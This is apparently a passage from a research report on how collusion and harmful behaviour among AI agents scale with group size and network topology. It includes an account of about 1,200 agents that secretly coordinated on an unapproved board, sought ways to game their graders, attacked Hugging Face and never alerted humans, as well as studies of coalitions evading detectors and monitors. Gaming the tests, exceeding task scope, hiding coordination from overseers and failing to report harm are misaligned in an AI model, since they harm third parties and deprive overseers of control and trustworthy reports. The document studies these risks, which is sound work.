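The result for a single shared claim implies a growth exponent near 1 for belief, where n is the number of adversaries rather than the size of the team. The experiment doesn't show whether honest members would be misled more in an office of ten agents with two adversaries or in an office of fifty with ten adversaries, where adversaries are also a fifth of the agents.

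### Fraud and false stories on a simulated platform

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studied much larger coalitions. The researchers simulated a social network and an online marketplace, by default with 900 honest agents and 100 malicious ones. They told the malicious agents to spread false stories or profit from fraud, so the results concern the harm a coalition does, not whether one would form without instructions. They measured how often honest agents liked, shared or commented on the coalition's posts, and how much they bought from its sellers.

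Some coalitions had a leader that assigned tasks to the rest. In the others, each agent watched the other members and decided for itself what to do. The leaderless coalitions did more harm in both settings. Ren and colleagues explain that a leader's instructions made the members behave alike, while independent members tried a wider range of approaches. If so, a coalition can grow without a leader having to keep track of everyone. But most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and a more capable leader might do better.

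Ren and colleagues varied the number of malicious agents in the false-story setting but not in the fraud setting. A single malicious agent reduced the spread of false stories, but more than 10 increased it significantly. The response from honest agents kept rising up to 100 malicious agents, though each additional one contributed less. It looks like the effect grows past a threshold and then starts to level off.

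A hundred malicious agents did more harm than one very active agent, even though the researchers held the malicious agents' total activity constant. The extra harm therefore came from spreading that activity across more accounts. Outside a simulation, adding agents would probably add activity too, so harm could rise faster.

The coalition's share of the platform grew with its size. If the number of honest agents stayed at 900, going from 1 malicious agent to 100 raised this share from about 0.1 to 10 per cent. To test whether larger societies are more vulnerable, researchers would have to keep the share at 10 per cent and compare platforms of, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents.

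*From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of security risks from AI agents, claims that collusion is not "a simple linear scaling" of what one fraudulent agent can do, because a group can create trust that a single agent can't. The single malicious agent's failure fits this claim. However, the measured curve flattens beyond the threshold.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of their hacking skills. Each agent had its own task and was not supposed to contact the others. About 1,200 of them communicated anyway, through a shared board that OpenAI had not approved. From 8 to 13 July, they posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

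The most detailed account is METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research studies AI safety. Its chief scientist and two METR staff members spent six days at OpenAI, where they examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of one internal model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Most of the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

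The agents had a common interest because many of their tasks were impossible. They still wanted a passing score, so they looked for ways to deceive the program that would mark their work. In the terms used above, they put weight on an objective of their own that conflicted with the purpose of the test. METR and Redwood Research found that this search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents seemed to hope the platform would hold information about how the marking worked.

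One agent coordinated much of the earlier work. It sent hundreds of assignments to others, about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and some recipients passed parts of their work on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with it. Other agents coordinated the attack itself, and members often specialised in different parts of it. The agents also developed rules for claiming a piece of work, asking others to pause and vetoing a plan. These rules sometimes failed, and some agents overwrote or duplicated one another's work.

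Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own task, often when they had little time left, so that others could learn from the results. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay, but it appears to have gone ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its word. The investigators saw little free-riding, even though an agent could have read everyone's findings and contributed nothing.

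### Who objected

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but few acted on this. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another limited its actions but continued to use stolen access. A third vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

None of the agents alerted a human. METR and Redwood Research searched all the agents' transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting was not their job, and some saw no easy way to do it. Others raised their concern on the board, which only agents read.

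Seeing others take part may have encouraged agents to join. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue, partly because "task impossible, peers doing it". At the height of the attack, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board took part. If agents become more willing to join as they see others join, a larger group could pass a tipping point that a smaller one would not reach. But of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, only 21 gave reasons to do with helping the group, while 97 expressed interest in how the marking worked. An AI model assigned these labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely.

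The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. The volume of data made this unavoidable, but it was awkward because the same model had taken part in the incident. They caught it making errors and warn that there are probably others. OpenAI also asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators' own report gives 26 June as the formal starting date, but nearly all their data came from 7 July or later.

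### One event, several explanations

The incident shows that more than a thousand agents can coordinate for days without instructions to do so, but not how the risk grows with the number of agents. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted about 63,000. The first figure covers three hours and the second about five days, so a growth exponent calculated from them, about 1.3, would combine the effects of more agents and more time.

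Large numbers could have mattered only because they made it more likely that at least one agent would start a board. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would do so. The chance of getting a board would then be 1 per cent in a test with 100 agents and 95 per cent in a test with 30,000. This is the same calculation as for independent leaks, and it assumes that agents behave the same way in larger groups. The actual agents may have been much more inclined than that to start a board, though, because they set up several, including an earlier one on the same day.

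The agents' training, rather than their number, could explain why they accepted requests from strangers on the board. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with others in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover whether this training led them to accept the requests. If it did, twenty agents with this training might form a coalition more readily than a thousand without it.

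The impossible tasks and generous time limits may also have contributed to the coalitions. To separate these causes, researchers could run the same test with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with and without the training, and with tasks that the agents can complete. If coalitions formed at every size with the training and at no size without it, the number of agents would matter much less than the incident suggests.

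### More members, more ways to be exposed

Any member of a secret coalition could report it. If each member independently does so with probability p, a coalition of m members stays secret with probability (1 − p)^m. If p is 1 per cent in a given month, the three members needed to win a vote in the office of five have a 97 per cent chance of keeping their secret that month. The chance falls to 77 per cent for the 26 members needed among 51 agents, and to 8 per cent for the 251 needed among 501.

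The physicist David Robert Grimes applied this reasoning to people in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). In his model, the chance that a conspiracy of N people comes to light within t years is

1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)),

where p is each member's chance of exposing it in a year. His estimate most favourable to the conspirators was about 4 in a million. At that rate, a plot can involve about 2,500 people if it is to have a 95 per cent chance of staying secret for five years, but only about 125 if it is to last a century. A faked moon landing that involved all of NASA's 411,000 staff at the time would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure within about four years.

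The formula caps the chance of exposure in the first year at 63 per cent, however many conspirators there are, because the term in brackets can't exceed 1. If each person has an independent chance of exposing the plot every year, the probability should be 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt), and the moon plot would reach 95 per cent in under two years. Grimes also considered plots whose members gradually die. In the version he first published, the chance that such a plot had already been exposed could fall over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. He published a correction later that year.

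Critics have objected more to Grimes's data than to his algebra. He estimated p, the yearly chance that any one member gives away the secret, from three exposed conspiracies, including the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed. The sample excludes conspiracies that remain secret, so the true p may be lower. But he also counted staff who may have known nothing about the secret, which would make his estimate too low for those who did know. Another case was the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated. The doctors published results in medical journals for decades, so it's doubtful that the study counts as a secret.

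### Copies as conspirators

The model's assumption that members act independently is a bigger problem for AI agents than for people. Copies of one AI model may all share the same inclination to report or stay silent, whereas people differ in conscience, grudges and fear of prison. If the copies do share it, adding members does little to raise the chance of exposure, as with the fifty office copies that either all leaked or all didn't.

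A shared inclination explains the Hugging Face incident better than independent decisions do. If each of the 1,200 agents had a 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, independently of the others, the chance that none would do so would be about 6 in a million. So the individual chance was far below 1 per cent, the agents' decisions were closely correlated, or both.

Copies don't behave identically, though, because each has its own task and history. One agent refused to join, while hundreds of others running the same model joined. Three to six considered telling a human, and some of the agents that stayed silent saw no easy way to do it. If OpenAI had given every agent a simple way to report, and even one had used it, people might have learned of the attack while it was under way. A larger group would then have put the coalition at greater risk of exposure, much as Grimes's model implies.

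However, one report may not end a coalition of agents. In simulations by Ren and colleagues, a detector periodically identified malicious agents and removed them. The remaining members responded by making their behaviour harder to distinguish from that of honest agents. The detector's average accuracy fell from 94.7 per cent at the second check to 91.3 per cent at the tenth. If accuracy means the share of all agents classified correctly, even the first figure is modest, because 90 per cent of the agents were honest at the start, so a detector that flagged nobody would then have scored 90 per cent.

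A coalition can also be discovered without any member reporting it, because more agents produce more activity. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents on one of OpenAI's internal systems caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI erased the messages that agents had left there and later restarted its tests. Within about a day, new agents were communicating again.

Messages between agents also leave a written record that a monitor can read. Nakamura and colleagues had an AI monitor check the private channel and report any coalition messages on the public board. In 40 paired runs with agents instructed to collude, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4 points. Their monitor was directed to the relevant channel. OpenAI, however, did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face while the attack was happening, Fortune reported, even though the agents had already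 written tens of thousands of messages.

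## Do large groups behave in ways that small ones do not?

In some experiments, larger groups of AI agents choose the same option almost every time, while small groups' choices vary from run to run. In others, larger groups stop reaching full agreement or split into lasting camps. These results conflict less than they seem to, because what the agents could see differed between experiments. None of the experiments measured collusion, but they show why a test with eight agents can be a poor guide to how eighty will behave.

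### Chance in small groups, tendency in large ones

Suppose the office agents need a common date format, and each starts with a 55 per cent chance of putting the day first. They repeatedly meet in random groups of three, and all three adopt the format that most of them use. *Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems*, a 2003 physics paper, finds that when a large population follows this rule and mixes freely, the option ahead at the start wins, and the time to full agreement grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. As in the majority vote on suppliers, a slight average tendency is more likely to decide the outcome in a larger group. Day-first is ahead at the start 59 per cent of the time with 5 agents, 76 per cent with 51 and 99 per cent with 501.

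If each of n agents has probability p of starting with day-first, that format leads by (2p − 1)n agents on average. Chance typically shifts the lead by about √n agents in either direction. The average lead exceeds this shift when n is above 1/(2p − 1)², which is 100 agents if p is 55 per cent and 2,500 if p is 51 per cent.

This is a critical size only in a loose sense. At 100 agents, day-first is ahead about 84 per cent of the time, but nothing abrupt happens there. *Physics of Agents* (2026) points out that a phase transition in the physicist's sense exists only as the number of agents goes to infinity. In a finite group, the change is gradual, and the "critical size" depends on the threshold one chooses.

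Agents often can't see what the majority has chosen and have to learn from one message at a time. Tanaka (2026) models this case in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* Each agent has a probability of using each of two words. At every step, a random speaker picks a word according to its probabilities, and a random listener shifts its own probabilities towards that word by a fraction α. Even if no agent prefers either word at the start, the group tends to end up agreeing, because a chance early choice makes the same choice more likely later. Agreement alone is therefore not evidence that the agents reached a good answer by reasoning.

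If speakers lean slightly towards one word, that word wins with a probability of about

1 / (1 + e^(−nh/α)),

where h measures the strength of the lean. The critical size is about α/h. For example, take an α of 0.5 and an h of 0.02, which means that an undecided speaker picks the favoured word 50.5 per cent of the time. The critical size is then 25. Five agents settle on the favoured word 55 per cent of the time, fifty do so 88 per cent of the time, and two hundred almost always do.

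With the same 50.5 per cent lean, the majority model has a critical size of 10,000. Tanaka's model has a smaller critical size because the lean affects every message, while in the majority model it affects only the first choice. So a preference too weak to notice in one agent can decide the outcome in a fairly small group if it recurs in every exchange.

Tanaka also ran this kind of game with GPT-4o agents that had to call something either "dog" or "cat". The winning word varied from run to run with 8 agents, but was "cat" every time with 800.

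### The naming game

The most thorough study of group size is *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026. It uses the naming game, in which two randomly paired agents each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if their choices match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five exchanges. Its instructions describe a game between two players and don't mention a wider group.

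The researchers tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) on eleven word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "short" and "tall". Every group consisted of copies of one model. They considered a group to have reached agreement when at least 98 per cent of its recent exchanges matched.

They chose word pairs likely to reveal social biases, and compared the word an agent picked before its first exchange with the word a group of 24 agents settled on. They found three distortions, all of which occurred with both Llama and GPT-4o. The table gives an example of each.

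| Distortion | Words | Preference of a single agent | Word that groups favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | American, Mexican | Mexican | Mexican, more strongly |
| Induced | White, African | Neither | African |
| Reversed | straight, gay | straight | gay |

The direction also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

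Flint and colleagues call these mismatches between what single agents prefer and what the group does "collective misalignment". The term can be misleading because, as Quadir explains in the university's announcement, it doesn't mean that the group has departed from human values. If a model's individual preference is a prejudice, the group's reversal of it may even be an improvement.

### From two agents to ten thousand

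Larger groups were more predictable with every model and word pair. For example, as the number of GPT-4o agents increased, the share of groups that settled on "African" rather than "White" rose from 63 to 72, 98 and then 100 per cent. Above some size, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word.

The group size at which chance stopped affecting the choice varied widely. With Llama, the choice between "short" and "tall" was already certain in groups of two, but with QwQ-32B, chance still affected the choice between "Black" and "White" in groups of up to about 10,000. In Llama groups, the reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only with six or more agents, so tests of groups of two to five would have missed it.

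The reversal is possible because a single agent's preference, as measured here, is its choice with an empty memory. After a few exchanges, when its memory contains both words, the same agent might prefer the other one. Small groups often agree within a few rounds, so the first choices largely decide the result. Larger groups use both words for longer, so the agents' responses to mixed memories have more influence.

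An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five exchanges can have only 1,365 different memories, including the empty one. Flint and colleagues could therefore record how likely the model was to choose each word for every possible memory. They then simulated agents that chose words according to these probabilities, which let them study groups far too large to run directly. The largest populations, up to a million agents according to Quadir, therefore involved no live model calls.

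The shortcut seems sound for this game. Simulated groups closely matched groups of live models in the three cases the researchers compared. They also checked 64 stored probabilities against repeated live answers from Phi-4 and found significant differences in four, when chance alone would produce about three. But agents that write freely and keep long records have far too many possible memories to list in such a table, so the result for a million agents may not extend to them.

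### The mean-field equation

In a very large group, chance differences average out, and one can follow the share of agents with each memory instead of tracking individuals. Physicists call this a mean-field description. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Flint and colleagues write its rate of change as

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j).

The first term covers agents that leave state k when a new exchange changes their memory, and the double sum covers agents that enter it. An agent that stays in state k is counted in both terms, so its contributions cancel. In a well-mixed group, an agent in state i meets one in state j with probability xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that the first agent then ends up in state k. The number of agents does not appear, because the equation describes the limit of an infinitely large group.

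The group has settled when every xₖ stays constant. This is possible when all the memories contain only one word, provided that an agent with such a memory always repeats the word. To check whether agreement on a word is stable, the researchers calculated whether a small deviation from it dies out or grows, much as May did for ecosystems.

For most combinations of model and word pair, agreement on the usual winner was stable, and sometimes agreement on the other word was stable too. With GPT-4o and Phi-4, both were stable for all eleven pairs. Large groups of these models chose the same word every time because all their agents started with empty memories. If most of the agents had already been using the other word, the group could have kept it.

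The equation also accounts for groups that never settled on one word. When Llama agents chose between "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, and large groups kept using both. This continued disagreement is also easier to predict in larger groups.

### When every agent sees everyone

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found a limit on agreement. In their experiment, each agent held one of two meaningless options. At each step, one randomly chosen agent read a list of all the other agents' choices and chose again, with no memory and without seeing its own previous choice. The researchers started each group with an even split and swapped the options' names at random, so that a model's preference for one name would cancel out.

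Let m be the number of agents that support the first option minus the number that support the second, divided by n. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for full agreement. For nearly all of the models, the chance that an agent chooses the first option approximately followed

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, makes this an S-shaped curve. The parameter β, which the researchers call the majority force, sets its steepness. If 60 per cent of the group supports an option, m is 0.2, and an agent chooses that option 55 per cent of the time when β is 0.5, 60 per cent when β is 1 and 77 per cent when β is 3. A small majority therefore shrinks when β is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. The same formula describes the tiny magnets in a piece of iron, which line up only if the temperature is low enough.

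A β above 1 produces a lasting majority, but full agreement requires more. When everyone else agrees, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of n, the expected number of dissenters is therefore about n × e^(−2β), which is below one only if

β > ½ ln n.

The required force is about 1.7 for 30 agents, 2.2 for 80 and 3.5 for 1,000. At a β of 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter at a time, so the whole group often agrees. A group of 1,000 has about 20 dissenters, and the chance that all of them join the majority at once is less than one in a hundred million. The expected wait for full agreement grows exponentially with the number of agents.

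For most models, β also fell as the list got longer. It dropped below the required level at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest size the researchers tried. They measured β at that size but don't report a run in which 1,000 Claude agents reached agreement.

The researchers also let groups that failed to agree split up according to their members' choices. A group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents kept splitting until the subgroups were small enough to stay together. One subgroup of 25 agreed quickly.

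The phrase "critical size" makes the loss of full agreement sound like a bigger change than it is. For 80 GPT-4o agents, the formula predicts about one dissenter. The majority disappears only when β falls to 1.

### Newer models and long lists

All ten models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier. In a later one, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposed opinions, such as globalism and nationalism. They added a term h for the model's own preference:

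P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

They varied the group size from 20 to 500 agents with three models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. The majority force stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew, whereas they had found a decline with older models. A level force could still be too weak for full agreement in a large enough group, because the required force rises from 1.5 with 20 agents to 3.1 with 500.

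*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers an explanation for the earlier decline. In its re-test, models followed a strong majority (75 per cent on one side) at every group size. As the list they read got longer, they became worse only at detecting weak majorities. The paper concludes that the limit comes from how models read a long list rather than how they influence one another.

The earlier experiment provides some evidence against this. De Marzo and colleagues gave the models simple counting tasks and found that performance did not change much as the lists got longer, so they attributed the decline to the social setting of the prompt. One could test the two explanations by giving each agent the totals, such as 52 against 48, instead of a list. If the limit disappeared, that would mean the models had been misreading the list.

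If *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* is right, a large group that starts evenly split may be unable to break the tie, while one of the same size that starts with a 75 per cent majority would quickly agree.

The starting point also mattered for newer models that were biased towards one opinion. On one political question, groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split always moved to the same side. When 90 per cent of the agents started on the other side, nearly all the groups stayed there. De Marzo and colleagues calculated that groups could get stuck like this on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60 per cent with a Gemini model and about 30 per cent with GPT-5 mini. A larger group would probably stay stuck longer, because more agents would have to change sides by chance at about the same time.

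### Certain in one study, impossible in the other

Increasing the group size made the outcome certain in the naming game, but it prevented Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o from reaching full agreement in the first experiment by De Marzo and colleagues. The two experiments differ in almost every way that could affect the results.

| | Flint and colleagues | De Marzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent sees | Its own last five exchanges | Every other agent's current choice |
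| Who updates | Both members of a random pair | One agent at a time |
| Reason to agree | Points for a match | None |
| Model's preference between the options | Left in | Cancelled by swapping names |
| Test of agreement | 98% of recent exchanges match | Every agent agrees |

The most important difference between the two experiments is probably how much of the group each agent sees. An agent in the naming game reads at most five exchanges, however large its group is. In the other experiment, each agent reads a full list of choices, so as the group grows, the list gets longer and a narrow majority gets harder to spot. In Tanaka's version with random pairs, groups of 800 GPT-4o agents consistently settled on one word. That group size is ten times the limit that De Marzo and colleagues found with full lists. The model's general ability can't explain the gap, because GPT-4o was used in both kinds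 of experiment. Repeating the full-list experiment with a random sample of five choices for each agent, and everything else unchanged, would show how much of the limit comes from the list.

The results also depend on how each experiment tests for agreement. In the naming game, about 1 per cent of agents, or 10 in a group of 1,000, can dissent without breaking the 98 per cent rule, whereas a single dissenter counts as failure in the other experiment.

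Random noise in the models' answers is an unlikely explanation. Flint and colleagues used a higher randomness setting than De Marzo and colleagues (0.5 versus 0.2), yet their large groups nearly always agreed.

Both results also depend on chance having less effect in larger groups. In the naming game, the less favoured word can win only by chance, so the favoured word becomes certain to win as the group grows. With full lists and a weak majority force, the last dissenters can all join the majority at the same moment only by chance, so full agreement becomes rare as the group grows.

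### Sixteen agents and a flag

Agents in these experiments have no information that could make one option correct. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) instead gave each agent a different piece of a hidden national flag and asked the group to identify the country. The agents talked in random pairs. Each kept its own piece and could remember up to eight messages.

With GPT-4o agents in this set-up, average accuracy rose up to 16 agents and then fell. A group counted as agreed if at least 85 per cent of its members named the same country, and as polarised if it had not agreed and at least two countries had 25 per cent support each. Larger groups agreed on a wrong country less often but were more often polarised. In one example, 4 agents lacked decisive evidence, 16 correctly agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru. The shift was gradual, so groups did not suddenly start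 to split at 16 agents.

Pavlova and Tanaka explain the shift with the same formula that gives the chance of at least one leak. Suppose 10 per cent of the pieces clearly show the right country, 4 per cent seem to show a rival, and the rest are ambiguous.

| Agents | Chance that at least one has clear evidence for the right country | Chance that at least one has evidence for the rival |
|---|---|---|
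| 4 | 34% | 15% |
| 16 | 81% | 48% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 93% |

In a group of four, probably no agent has clear evidence, and the agents may agree on a wrong answer by chance. In groups of intermediate size, often at least one agent knows the right answer and none is confident of the rival. Large groups usually contain some agents who are confident of the right answer and some who are confident of the rival. In the model, these confident agents never change their answers, while the others copy whoever they hear. If the others copy both sides equally readily, about 71 per cent of a large group ends up naming the right country and 29 per cent the rival.

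The model explains the camps better than it explains the drop in accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that if agents copy equally readily, average accuracy should keep rising with group size. To reproduce the peak, they had to assume that uncertain agents lean towards the rival in some cases. They also chose some of the model's settings because these gave results similar to the experiment's.

They then tried to correct the groups by giving an eighth of the agents in each group an informative piece of the flag. This raised accuracy by 40 percentage points with 8 agents but by only about 17 with 128. If this holds elsewhere, a safeguard that informs a fixed share of agents would become less effective as the group grew.

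Private evidence also explains why GPT-4o agents split into camps here but not in the naming game, where no agent had a lasting reason to disagree with the others. Pavlova and Tanaka argue that a split can be less dangerous than agreement on a false belief, because some agents still hold the belief needed to correct the others.

### From conventions to collusion

Flint and colleagues expect group size to affect collusion too, but they didn't test this. Tacit collusion resembles a convention in some ways. When the travel and supplies agents let each other's overruns pass, each is responding to what the other usually does. If collusion spread through a group as words do in Tanaka's model, it would be hard to predict how large groups behave from studying small ones.

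The next table applies his formula to three imaginary models, whose agents collude in 60, 50 and 40 per cent of test runs with eight agents. The exponent describes how the expected number of colluding agents grows, assuming that either the whole group colludes or nobody does.

| Runs with collusion, n = 8 | Runs with collusion, n = 80 | Colluding agents expected, n = 8 | Colluding agents expected, n = 80 | Exponent |
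|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 4.8 | 79 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 4.0 | 40 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 2% | 3.2 | 1.4 | −0.4 |

The first and last models would be hard to tell apart in 20 test runs with eight agents, but with eighty agents one would nearly always collude and the other almost never would. A larger group can make collusion much more or much less likely, depending on whether the agents lean toward or against it. Testing a single agent may not show which way they lean, since the reversals in the naming game appeared only in groups.

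These figures could be different for collusion. Both words in the naming game earn the same points, whereas a colluding agent may gain more by defecting. A price cartel among equal sellers needs nearly all of them to take part, so the one or two dissenters that De Marzo and colleagues' formula predicts near the critical size could break it. A coalition that needs only a majority vote could easily survive the same number of dissenters.

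The way a system grows may matter as much as its final size. GPT-4o groups in the naming game could stay with either word once they had agreed on it. If collusion is similarly stable and a firm's first eight agents start colluding by chance, the collusion could persist as the firm slowly adds more agents, even if eighty agents that started together would almost never collude. Researchers could test this by comparing groups that start at full size with groups that grow to it.

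## How does the pattern of connections change the risk?

In the experiments on agreement, agents either met one random partner at a time or read everyone's choices. In most real systems, each agent is linked to only some of the others, so the effect of a new agent depends on the links it adds. When a system grows from a hundred agents to ten thousand, a bad habit survives barely more easily if the agents form a chain, but about a hundred times more easily in a complete graph, where every agent is linked to every other. But dense links can also protect a group if its agents compare messages instead of passing on whatever they receive.

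### The infection model

The standard epidemiological model for diseases that people can catch repeatedly also fits habits that spread by message. Suppose one office agent starts copying customers' home addresses into its messages, and other agents that read them pick up the habit. An agent with the habit passes it to each of its contacts at a rate β and drops it at a rate δ. If β is 0.05 a day and δ is 1 a day, the agent keeps the habit for a day on average and has about a 5 per cent chance of passing it to any one contact in that time.

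The habit survives if β/δ is above a threshold that depends on the network. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) takes its definition from earlier work by Chakrabarti and colleagues. Below the threshold, the spread dies out exponentially, and above it, the spread persists and can break out across the network. The usual formula for the threshold is

1/λ₁,

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the link matrix. This matrix is a grid with a row and a column for every agent. It has a 1 wherever two agents are linked and a 0 everywhere else.

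The eigenvalue measures how quickly the possible routes for a habit multiply. One can find it by hand by giving every agent the number 1, then repeatedly replacing each agent's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. The numbers soon grow by a steady average factor per step, which is λ₁.

In a complete graph of five agents, every agent's number goes from 1 to 4 to 16 to 64, so λ₁ is 4. In a star of five, the centre's number goes 1, 4, 4, 16, 16 and each outer agent's goes 1, 1, 4, 4, 16. These numbers quadruple every two steps, which is an average factor of 2 per step, so λ₁ is 2. In a chain, the two end agents have one neighbour each and the others have two, so λ₁ stays just below 2.

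| Topology | λ₁ | λ₁, n = 100 | λ₁, n = 10,000 | Threshold, n = 100 | Threshold, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | n − 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Star | √(n − 1) | 9.95 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Four links per agent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chain | 2cos(π/(n + 1)) | just under 2 | just under 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With β/δ at 0.05, the habit can persist in a complete graph of more than 21 agents or a star of more than 401, but it dies out in a chain of any length. λ₁ never exceeds the largest number of links that any one agent has (*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*, 2025), so a firm that caps the links per agent also caps λ₁, however many agents it adds. Similarly, a constant number of links per agent removed the effect of size from May's stability condition. According to *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010), the network affects the threshold only through λ₁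 in a wide range of spreading models, including ones with temporary immunity.

Just above the threshold, the number of agents with the habit grows faster than linearly with group size. Growth approaches linear in larger groups, because the share of agents with the habit can't exceed 100 per cent. In a complete graph, the model predicts that this share settles at 1 − δ/(β(n − 1)). With the same rates, that is half of 41 agents, 80 per cent of 101 and 98 per cent of 1,001. The growth exponent is about 1.5 between the first two sizes and 1.1 between the last two.

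### Approximations behind the threshold

The formula wrongly assumes that neighbours' states are independent. When an agent picks up a habit, the neighbour it came from usually still has it, so the link between them is no use for spreading the habit further. That wastes one link in two on a chain, but only one in 99 in a complete graph of a hundred agents. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014) shows that without this assumption, 1/λ₁ is only a lower bound on the threshold. A habit below this bound dies out quickly, but one above it may too. *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models* (Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi, 2016) mentions the star as a case where the bound is not tight, so the star's critical size of 401 is probably too low. Every habit eventually disappears from a finite network, so "persists" here means "lasts for a very long time".

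The complete graph's disadvantage also depends on agents keeping the same message rate per link as they gain links. The disadvantage comes entirely from the extra messages that the extra links carry. If each agent instead divides a fixed number of messages equally among its contacts, the threshold is the same for every connected topology, and the habit persists only if an agent passes it on more than once, on average, before dropping it.

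The model suits habits and false beliefs better than secrets, because an agent can stop including addresses in its messages, but a leak can't be undone once the agent has read Anna's salary. For secrets, it is more useful to ask how many agents a message reaches and how much detail it loses on the way. MAMA measured these more directly. Complete graphs leaked the most, and chains or trees leaked the least.

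### A million agents in about thirty rounds

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated the case where contacts don't increase with the size of the group. In each round, up to a million agents formed random pairs. One agent in each pair asked a question and the other answered, and harmful content could pass only from the asker to the answerer. If c is the share of agents that carry the content, β the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, then

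dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

The factor of 2 is there because only half of the agents ask in any round. The content spreads if β is more than twice γ, and the share of agents carrying it then settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With a β of 0.8 and a γ of 0.1, for example, 75 per cent of the agents end up carrying it, whether there are a thousand or a million, so the number of carriers is proportional to n.

Content takes only slightly longer to spread through a larger system. When one agent carries it at the start, the number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of n. If every asker passes the content on and no agent ever loses it, reaching a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million. In the simulations, nearly all of a million agents carried the content after 27 to 31 rounds. A defender of a much larger system would have hardly any extra time to react.

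All the agents were copies of LLaVA-1.5, an early model that reads images and text, so whatever affected one was likely to affect the rest. Gu and colleagues also drew new pairs of agents in every round, which let the content keep reaching new agents. If the content instead moved along a chain of a million agents at one step per round, it could take nearly a million rounds to reach the last one.

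### Small teams with one bad member

Other early experiments used fixed networks but only a few agents. In *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), six agents answered questions while one of them insisted on false answers. The table shows the percentage of answers the other five got right after ten rounds, as reported in the peer-reviewed 2025 version. Before any discussion, the averages were about 94, 64 and 87 per cent.

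| Topology | Facts | Common sense | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 84.2 | 65.4 | 83.7 |
| Ring | 78.2 | 61.4 | 83.9 |
| Tree | 75.0 | 57.5 | 83.0 |
| Star | 66.8 | 53.5 | 84.8 |
| Complete graph | 80.4 | 58.3 | 85.8 |

The position of the misleading agent explains Yu and colleagues' results better than the number of links does. They conclude that highly connected systems are more vulnerable, but the complete graph, which has the most links, did second best on facts and best on maths. The published centrality scores match a misleading agent at the end of the chain, at the root of the tree and in the centre of the star, so the topologies differed in that agent's position as well as in their links.

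The star's published efficiency score also fits a network in which the outer agents form a ring, like one of the topologies in MAMA. In that network, each normal agent reads answers from the centre and two outer neighbours, and one of the three is false. In the complete graph, only one in five is false, because each normal agent also reads the answers of the other normal agents.

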